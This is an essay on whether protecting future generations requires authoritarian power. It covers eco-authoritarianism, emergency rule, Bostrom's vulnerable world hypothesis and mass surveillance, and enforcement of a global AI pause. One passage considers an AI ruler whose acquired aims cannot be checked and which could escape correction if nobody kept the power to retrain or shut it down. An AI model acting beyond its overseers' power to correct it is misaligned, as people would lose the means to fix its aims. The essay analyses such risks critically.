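Dahl agreed with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He also distinguished between authority that people delegate and authority that they give away. American officials with nuclear responsibilities hold delegated power, grew up in a democratic culture and may care what the public thinks. Guardians would hold power permanently, and their subjects could remove them only by revolution. The guardians would also have little respect for public opinion, since they would consider it ignorant.

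Good character might not be enough even if it lasted. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, argues that every ruler depends on a group of supporters who could replace the ruler. When the group is small, as in most dictatorships, private rewards are the cheapest way to keep its members loyal. A dictator who spent the generals' share on future generations would give the generals a reason to replace him. Voters are selfish too, but there are too many of them to bribe individually, so elected leaders have to rely more on policies that benefit many people.

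A government may also abandon a good aim when it becomes inconvenient. From the 1980s, Egypt's authoritarian government protected large parts of the Sinai peninsula with a speed that impressed conservationists. In the early 2000s the same government, still under President Hosni Mubarak, removed some of these protections to make room for tourism.

### Succession

Jonas expected people to make sacrifices for decades, so the tyranny he discussed would have to outlast its first ruler. Popper had pointed out that a benevolent dictator who sets out to rebuild society will probably not live to finish, and if his successors want something else, people will have suffered for nothing. Even if nine successions in ten produced a ruler as good as the last, the chance of ten such successions in a row would be about 35 per cent.

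The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who wrote a classic of Stoic philosophy, is the usual example of a philosopher on the throne. The four emperors before him had no surviving sons and adopted capable men as heirs. Marcus had a son, Commodus, who succeeded him in 180 and ruled so badly that conspirators murdered him twelve years later, and civil war followed.

Rulers who want to choose a successor on merit may create a rival if they name an heir early, but if they name nobody, ambitious people will start to fight over the position. European monarchies eventually settled on the eldest son. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs who reigned between 1000 and 1800, and found that kings were less likely to lose their thrones where this rule applied. The rule worked because it left no room for argument about who was best, a question that a government of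 the wise would have to decide. China instead limited presidents to two terms in its 1982 constitution, but the legislature removed the limit in 2018, while Xi Jinping was in office.

### Correcting mistakes

Popper thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to focus on the question "Who should rule?" It invites answers such as "the wise" or "the good", but he thought actual rulers were seldom wiser or better than average. He proposed asking instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage. He saw the essential feature of a democracy as the citizens' ability to get rid of their government without bloodshed. He did not claim that majorities are wise, so the pessimistic half of the jury theorem does not refute him.

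He also saw that even a benevolent dictator needs criticism. A ruler reorganizing a whole society has to hear complaints to know whether his measures are helping, but he has to discourage complaints to get the measures through. China's delay in ending its one-child limit fits this pattern.

Dahl reached a similar conclusion by comparing the worst outcomes. He said that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast therefore favours democracy when applied to governments, at least where democracy and authoritarian rule would have a similar chance of preventing a catastrophe. Dahl added that people learn from their mistakes in governing themselves, and lose the chance to develop morally if guardians decide everything for them.

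Voters can also throw out a government for doing the right thing. Australia put a price on carbon emissions in 2012. The opposition made abolishing it a central promise in the 2013 election, won, and repealed it the following year. And voters can't punish what they never hear about, as at Hanford. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how secrecy made it easier for France to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its nuclear tests in Polynesia. Van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that no current view of nuclear strategy makes these weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. Dahl gave good reasons not to hand the bomb to guardians, but democracies have in effect let a few people control it.

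### Power for an emergency

A temporary dictatorship would avoid some of these problems because it would end before it needed a successor. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) argues that such power can be legitimate. In his terms, a government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its people safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means democratically and with respect for individual rights. Normally a government can have both. When it cannot, Mittiga puts safety first, because nobody can enjoy rights in a society that has collapsed.

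He applies this to climate change. He thinks that if less drastic measures would fail, a government might legitimately restrict meat, censor climate disinformation, bar people with close ties to polluting industries from office, or let a court of climate experts strike down laws. Drawing on the ethics of war, he says such measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. He says he means this as a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarianism, and that people who dislike the conclusion should prevent the emergency. Jonas made almost the same defense of himself in 1987.

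This argument is weakest in its claim that emergency rule would be "temporary". A war or an epidemic ends, but Mittiga himself expects climate change to be disruptive for a long time. He objects to emergencies declared against something as ill-defined as terrorism, and says one has kept the United States in a continuous state of exception since 2001. A climate emergency would have a clearer cause, but its end might be no easier to identify. A government would also have to show that democratic measures could not work, though often that same government has not seriously tried them. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* blames the failure of Western climate policy on too little democracy and calls for democracy to be radically renewed.

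In 2015 the philosopher Dan Shahar answered the newer eco-authoritarians. Unlike earlier ones, they looked to China rather than the Soviet Union and did not want central planning, but they still wanted governments unconstrained by citizens' rights and democratic procedure. Shahar argued that the failings of liberal democracy do not make this alternative attractive, and that nobody could guarantee an ecological elite would govern well, let alone for generations.

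The political scientists Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argued against climate emergency powers in the *Journal of Democracy*, and again in Review of Democracy's *Why Eco-authoritarianism Is Not the Solution* (2025). Mittiga's reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), described their position on such powers as "a resounding no". Lazar and Wallace wrote in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025) that they took the climate threat with the utmost seriousness, and that eco-authoritarianism was not a straw man.

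### How governments have used emergency powers

Emergency rule has sometimes worked as its defenders hope. The Romans appointed dictators for up to six months at a time, and for about three centuries they generally gave up their power. During the Second World War the British Parliament postponed elections year by year, while the government rationed food and directed people to jobs. In July 1945, with Japan still fighting, voters removed Winston Churchill. Britain is also hard to square with Jonas's argument, because a democracy imposed years of hardship on its people with broad consent.

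The failures are at least as well known. Sulla revived the Roman dictatorship in 82 BC without a time limit, and Caesar later held it for life. In February 1933 the German government suspended civil liberties under the emergency article of the constitution after a fire in the parliament building, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazis' defeat. Lesser emergency powers also tend to outlast the reasons for granting them. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic, and in 2022 the government replaced the pandemic emergency with one over the war in Ukraine.

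Individual examples can support either side, so comparisons of many countries are more useful. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises themselves may explain some of this difference, and some leaders may have declared an emergency because they already wanted more power.

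In 2022 the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared natural disasters of similar severity and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. A flood is not much like slow climate change, and poor government may explain both the constitutions and the deaths, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that freeing leaders from constraint makes people safer.

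### Governing by discussion

Other philosophers accepted Jonas's concern for the future and looked for a democratic way to act on it. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics in Germany alongside Jürgen Habermas, held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in an open discussion where only the arguments count. He thought that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted this principle, because arguing with people means treating their objections as deserving an answer. His ethics therefore did not need Jonas's metaphysics of living things. A noble lie fails Apel's test because it works only while the people it affects cannot discuss it.

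In the 1980s Apel objected that Jonas was too concerned with preserving humanity and not enough with emancipating it. In 1973 Apel had set two goals: to ensure the survival of the actual human community, and to bring it closer to an ideal one where everybody can take part in decisions. Humanity must survive to pursue the second goal, which in turn gives survival its purpose. Yet the unborn cannot join a discussion, so the living must still speak for them. Apel also accepted that responsible politicians cannot rely on everyone else to argue in good faith, so he allowed them to act strategically where they must, as long as they worked towards conditions in which they would no longer need to. This makes his position closer to Jonas's than the contrast between discussion and tyranny suggests.

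Pommier (2019), in *The Problem of Environmental Democracy*, uses Jonas's own principle as the basis for a deliberative conception of politics, in which citizens decide by reasoning together. France tried something similar in 2019 and 2020, when 150 people chosen by lot spent months studying how to cut emissions. They made 149 proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a ban on some domestic flights, but President Emmanuel Macron rejected the speed limit and parliament weakened many of the others. The proposals give some support to Jonas's hope that ordinary people can bear the "grim truth", though the 150 had time and expert help that most voters never get.

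Lyra Neto (2020), in *Viver é melhor que sonhar*, points out that Jonas criticized only representative democracy. Lyra Neto prefers the scheme of the American social theorist Murray Bookchin, in which citizens govern their towns directly through assemblies. He thinks a benevolent tyranny is not worth the risk, because it would provide the means for a green autocracy as frightening as ecological catastrophe.

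There is good evidence that communities can restrain themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers enforced it themselves for centuries, which is not what we would expect from Hardin's account of the herders. But they could see each other's cows, and overgrazing hurt them directly. An assembly has much less reason to restrain a local factory or laboratory if most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

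### Offices for future generations

Some parliaments have appointed someone to speak for the unborn, who in Jonas's words have no lobby. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and gave the job to a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from the government and ask for time to comment on bills, which in practice let him delay them. When his term ended in 2006, the politicians appointed nobody to replace him, and in 2010 they abolished the post. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage. In 2012 a new government reduced the post to deputy ombudsman.

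Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan to spend more than a billion pounds on a motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, and it is unclear how much her objections influenced the decision. She had no veto, but she could review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, and they had to publish their responses.

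The two offices with more power to obstruct did not last long, while the Welsh one, which can only advise, has survived, though three offices are too few for firm conclusions. One would expect this pattern when future people have no votes and present majorities can abolish their spokesman. A constitutional guarantee, as Jonas suggested in 1987, would make abolition harder, but living people would have to adopt it and could amend it. Such an office also avoids the worst dangers of guardianship, because parliament can replace a foolish or corrupt commissioner.

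### Could AI be the well-informed ruler?

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh took up the question in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The title refers to the all-powerful state that Hobbes thought people needed to protect them from one another. *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022) recounts the book's opening story, in which an eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years. He is delighted that humanity has saved nature, until he realizes that smart technologies now control everybody's behaviour and the green world has become a prison.

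In a later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), Coeckelbergh imagines an AI that governs the earth because people would otherwise destroy it. He compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who holds that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it. He calls this scenario science fiction. In a milder form, an AI could steer people towards greener choices without forbidding anything, which he thinks is close to what companies already do when their software recommends purchases. He objects that people steered this way would be free from interference but would no longer govern themselves, because the steering bypasses their reason.

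Coeckelbergh rejects both green dictatorship and the idea that freedom means being left alone. Following Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he understands freedom as what people are able to do with their lives, including taking part in politics. A tax or a ban can then increase freedom if it protects the conditions for a good life, which helps explain why environmental laws need not be tyrannical. But Isaiah Berlin, from whom Coeckelbergh takes the distinction between negative and positive freedom, warned in 1958 that rulers can use the idea of positive freedom to claim that they are coercing people for the sake of those people's true freedom. Coeckelbergh's insistence on democratic decisions guards against this, but it leaves open what to do if voters refuse. Ritter also asks whether strong democratic institutions with a global reach are politically possible.

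An AI ruler would avoid some of the weaknesses of human guardians. It would not grow old or, if machines or willing officials carried out its orders, need private favours to keep generals loyal. It could also read every report itself. But people and firms would still supply many of those reports, and would have the same reasons to falsify them as Chinese companies that falsified their emissions data. Dahl's objection about moral choices also applies, because more computing power would not settle how much risk a society should accept for the sake of its descendants.

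Someone would also have to give the system its aims, and researchers cannot yet reliably check what aims an AI has acquired in training. If its makers kept the power to retrain it or switch it off, they would be the real guardians, and citizens would need some way to remove them. If no one kept that power, no one could correct a mistake in its aims.

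## How much surveillance would it take to stop a dangerous technology everywhere?

Jonas worried mostly about damage that whole populations do slowly, through what they consume and how many children they have. A weapon that anybody could make at home would be a different problem, because a government would have to stop every person who wanted to use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that general protection against such inventions would take close surveillance of everyone and some means of making every state cooperate. He left open whether people should want either.

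### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

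In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government can close the physics departments, but the physicists will wonder why, and some will work out the reason. After the first few cities are destroyed, the government can confiscate glass and batteries. It enforces the ban by paying informants, raiding homes, monitoring people continuously and perhaps executing offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

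The example shows that physicists' safety in 1933 depended on a fact of nature they could not yet have known. It does not show that any weapon of this kind is possible.

### When is a world vulnerable?

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even those that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many want money, status or comfort, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

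Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
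|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
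| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though only if everyone else is cautious too |

The slow ruin that Jonas feared belongs to Type 2b, where Bostrom is just as pessimistic about self-interest. He imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting them took 2 per cent, this would help only if the saving fell between the two figures.

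Yet Type 2b dangers seldom call for mass surveillance. Emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Surveillance of citizens would also do little to prevent a nuclear first strike, and Bostrom notes that governments' control over their own populations has helped them fight bloodier wars. His case for watching everyone therefore depends mainly on Type 1 dangers, weapons that are easy to make.

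### Why stopping almost everyone is not enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would misuse an easily made weapon. This is a guess, but even at one in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight.

If each of the eight destroyed a city, the loss would be horrifying but would still fall short of Bostrom's threshold. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, one attacker would be enough to reach it. If the police stopped 99.99 per cent of plotters, an average of 0.8 would still succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 55 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one plotter in 800,000.

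By the same arithmetic, every country would have to take part. If countries with 80 million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, stayed outside the system, they would be home to 80 of the 8,000, ten times as many as the police would miss under the 99.9 per cent system. Bostrom writes that, for a pathogen of this kind, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or some equally reliable safeguard. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be, in his words, a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. For a democrat, this is the most troubling part of his argument, because a country's citizens could reject surveillance in a free vote and other governments would still have grounds to override them.

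Bostrom estimates that halving the number of malicious people, the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from Type 1 weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause disaster with a given weapon. The number could be one, ten, a hundred or far more, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of the possibilities if they span three powers of ten and 5 per cent if they span six.

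Near-perfect policing would also catch many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that ratio, the authorities could wrongly suspect only one person in 10,000 worldwide. If they wrongly suspected one in 1,000, they would imprison about 8 million innocent people.

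### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI software interprets the sound and pictures as they arrive. When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers.

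Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about 140 dollars, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the bill would have been just under 1.1 trillion dollars. That was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, or 0.8 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, so his claim was true only on the second measure. At the same price per person today, the bill would be slightly under 1 per cent even at market rates. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, provided it worked as advertised.

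He does not say how he arrived at 140 dollars or how many officers it would pay for. If half of it went on wages of 14,000 dollars a year, roughly the average output per person worldwide, it would pay for one officer per 200 people, or about 40 million officers. East Germany's secret police had a similar ratio in 1989, about one full-time employee per 180 people. But it takes four or five officers to staff one desk day and night, so each officer on duty would be responsible for nearly a thousand people, and the scheme would be affordable only if software did almost all the watching.

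Software can now do much more of the work of surveillance. After publishing *Deep Utopia* in 2024, Nick Bostrom told Spencer Greenberg in an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, that governments had been able to record everyone's phone calls for decades but had needed human analysts to go through them. He thought current AI could analyse what everybody says and writes, including what they think of the government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance.

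But detecting criticism of the government is probably easier than detecting a new weapon. Software can learn from millions of examples of political complaint, but nobody has examples of people preparing a weapon that has just been invented. Bostrom acknowledges that success would depend on how visible the preparations were and whether observers could tell them apart from harmless activity. A surveillance system could therefore be good enough to suppress dissent long before it could detect the weapons it was built to find.

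### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom says his analysis provides a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says he has not settled whether these changes would be desirable on balance. His practical suggestions are much milder and include background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and more work on detecting disease outbreaks.

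Bostrom argues that a full surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. States could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it could make oppression more likely, but he says the risk might be worth accepting. He also writes that, for his hypothesis, one dominant superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

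Jonas argued similarly in 1979. Like Bostrom, he supposed that a catastrophe was coming, asked what kind of power could prevent it, and stopped short of recommending that power. Readers of both have disagreed about how much it matters that the argument is conditional. An online commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that Tabarrok had treated Bostrom as an advocate of positions he had only analysed. The complaint is fair, and Bostrom stated the limits of his argument more clearly than Jonas did. But a reader who thinks the hypothesis is probably true will find strong support for surveillance in Bostrom's paper and only a short account of the reasons against it.

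Bostrom expected less resistance from the public than Jonas did. Jonas was looking for a government that could impose hardship on an unwilling majority, whereas Bostrom's police would stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns. Voters could in principle approve such a system, and Bostrom expected them to demand it after seeing several cities destroyed. But if the system had to be ready before any such disaster, it would meet the resistance Jonas expected, because people would have to give up their privacy to prevent something that had never happened.

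Bostrom has not endorsed the system since. He told Greenberg that he had chosen the name "freedom tag" to emphasize its Orwellian character. He said he instinctively sided with individuals against the state apparatus, but probably did not know what would make the future go best. He suggested a small village as an example of benign transparency, because people there know a lot about one another and a cheat cannot just move on to the next victim. Unlike villagers, who can all watch each other, people wearing freedom tags could not watch the officers.

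### Evidence for a black ball

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the danger was growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about a draft of the paper, he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking and other means, but that he had yet to see anyone present data showing such a trend. He also warned against designing policies around very unlikely but extreme events, citing the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law."

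Bostrom can answer that one discovery would be enough, and that no trend before 1933 would have warned anyone about easy nukes. He would be right, but that also makes the hypothesis, like Jonas's prophecies of doom, compatible with a long and reassuring record. The missing evidence still matters, because Bostrom ties the case for surveillance to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no figure for that probability, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent has far less reason to accept the freedom tag than someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

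The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which Bostrom cites, is evidence that the motive he describes exists, because its members wanted to kill on a huge scale and sought nuclear and biological weapons. But the case also counts against his argument. The sect had money and trained scientists, yet its anthrax attack in 1993 failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview from February 2026, Bostrom said he thought AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from making civilization that vulnerable. He had earlier told Greenberg that the likeliest black balls were things made possible by intermediate levels of AI, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. He also mentioned automated propaganda and AI surveillance, which is closely related to his own remedy.

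Civilization could also collapse without a black ball. David Manheim argued in "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020) that complex, tightly connected societies may become so fragile that a combination of ordinary failures brings them down. Preventive policing would do little to stop such a collapse, since nobody would be planning it.

### Defence and foresight

Surveillance might be unnecessary if people could protect themselves, for instance with vaccines and protective equipment. A defender of Bostrom replied in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a "black ball" is a technology that devastates civilization by default, so assuming one exists already assumes that such defences fail. The reply is logically sound, but it limits the argument for surveillance to technologies that defeat these defences, and it is harder to show that any exist.

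*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic view of relying on defensive technology, because it would have to be effective enough in every relevant domain. The requirement for surveillance is just as strict, because it would have to work in every country. A partial defence can still be useful, since a vaccine that protects most people could turn a pandemic that kills billions into one that kills millions. Partial surveillance is not useful in this way, because police who catch most plotters do not reduce the harm from the one they miss.

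The Serbian astronomer Ćirković thinks the urn metaphor makes invention look too random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for the journal that had published Bostrom's paper, he proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He says a good mechanic can see what is likely to fail in a car without knowing every part. But mechanics have many breakdowns to learn from, while nobody has seen a civilization destroy itself by inventing something. A detailed map would also show malicious people where to look. Szilard had the same problem, because he could not warn his colleagues without spreading the idea. Bostrom accepts part of the suggestion when he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which assumes that people can sometimes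 tell them apart in advance.

Ćirković also suggests that oppression creates some of the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, though a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. How much the effect matters depends on how good the surveillance is. If oppression doubled the number of plotters from 8,000 to 16,000 and the police still stopped 99.9 per cent, 16 would get through instead of eight, far fewer than with no police at all. If the police could stop only half, 8,000 would get through, as many as with no police or oppression, and society would have given up its privacy without becoming safer.

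### Who watches the officers?

Governments often use surveillance for purposes other than the stated one. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a special committee of the European Parliament documented many cases of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. In Poland, for example, someone used spyware that its maker sells only to governments to hack the phone of the opposition senator Krzysztof Brejza dozens of times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. Under a regime without the courts and opposition press that these countries had, the public might never learn of such abuse.

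To guard against this danger, Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve before the system can operate, and that officials should see only the information they need. He also imagines the software sending an anonymous video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who vote on whether the police should investigate further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that operators wipe the memories of AI monitors, so that no archive of private lives exists to be misused. Such designs could make abuse much harder while the rules are in force. They offer less protection against a government that decides to change the rules, especially if it can use the same system to detect every attempt to organize resistance.

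Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that better surveillance could expose people plotting a coup as well as terrorists, though it could also help regimes entrench themselves. Surveillance can protect a democracy like this only while the people running the surveillance are loyal to the constitution, and officials have varied motives, like anyone else. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, about 40 of the 40 million officers would belong to the apocalyptic residual.

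*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly that longtermists, who place great moral importance on the distant future, sometimes give too little weight in their analyses to economics, political science, law and public choice, the study of how officials pursue their own interests. This criticism applies to Bostrom's paper, which examines the motives of would-be killers in detail but covers abuse by governments in a few paragraphs. Christopher Hobson and Olaf Corry raised a similar worry in 2023, when they asked whether efforts to protect humanity as a whole might globalize power instead.

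The two risks also differ in severity. Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation from which civilization might recover. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough. By his standards, then, even a fairly small chance of permanent tyranny could outweigh a larger chance of the disaster that surveillance was meant to prevent.

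### Restricting materials and knowledge

Controlling the ingredients of a weapon is much less intrusive than watching everyone who might build one. This has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and Bostrom notes that no terrorist group is believed to have ever had one. He recommends a similar approach in biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. But he argues that this cannot work for every technology, because the ingredients may be as common as glass and batteries.

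Secrets are harder to control. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on fission, but others refused. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, after the government had tried to stop it in court. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If each of 100 scientists has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a secret, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. Even if they all kept quiet, someone else could make the same discovery.

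How much surveillance it takes to stop a dangerous technology depends largely on whether the technology needs something scarce. Inspectors who can account for the world's plutonium do not have to watch people at home. The most advanced AI systems also need something scarce, large numbers of specialized chips, so governments that wanted to restrict these systems could begin by monitoring chips and data centres rather than individuals.

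## Would a global AI pause need an authoritarian state to enforce it?

Some people who fear advanced AI want a global AI pause, an internationally enforced halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that worries mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" if anyone builds it with present methods. If so, a halt would have to hold in every country, perhaps for decades, and critics have argued that only a tyranny could enforce it.

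### The police-state objection

Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, made this objection in 2023, some months after an open letter called for a six-month pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubted that governments would agree on a worldwide halt, because each would gain so much by refusing or cheating. Belrose thought that if they did agree, enforcing the halt would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe. Belrose left the detailed case for this to Barnett.

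Barnett was considering an indefinite halt that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He compared it to the effort to eliminate tax havens, which survive because a country can profit by not cooperating. A country that kept developing AI during a halt could profit far more. Barnett concluded that a long halt would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with the countries that refused to join.

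Barnett also expected enforcement to become harder every year. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made computers ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed. They often come from small teams who publish their ideas, and stopping this work would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. He thought a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

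He did not accuse advocates of wanting such a state. He even agreed that it would be better than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for one was far too weak. Jonas also thought tyranny would be better than ecological ruin, but he believed the danger was real.

Neither Belrose nor Barnett was responding to a detailed plan. Belrose complained that most proposals at the time did not even cover research on computer hardware. Advocates have since written much more detailed proposals.

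### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with a commentary on each article. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. They want the United States and China to lead, because most advanced AI development takes place there. The two countries would form an Executive Council, each with a veto over its decisions, and the Council could admit other countries later. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it.

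The central rule would limit AI training, the process of adjusting the billions of numbers inside a system until it performs well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

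The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues propose that anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, would have to register them and keep them in a declared facility. Owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴.

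Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other methods to check that the registered chips were not training anything forbidden. If someone suspected a secret site, the Council could order an inspection, and the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own satellites and spies to watch the other, which the draft allows.

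Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them, so governments would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers train it outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing that research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

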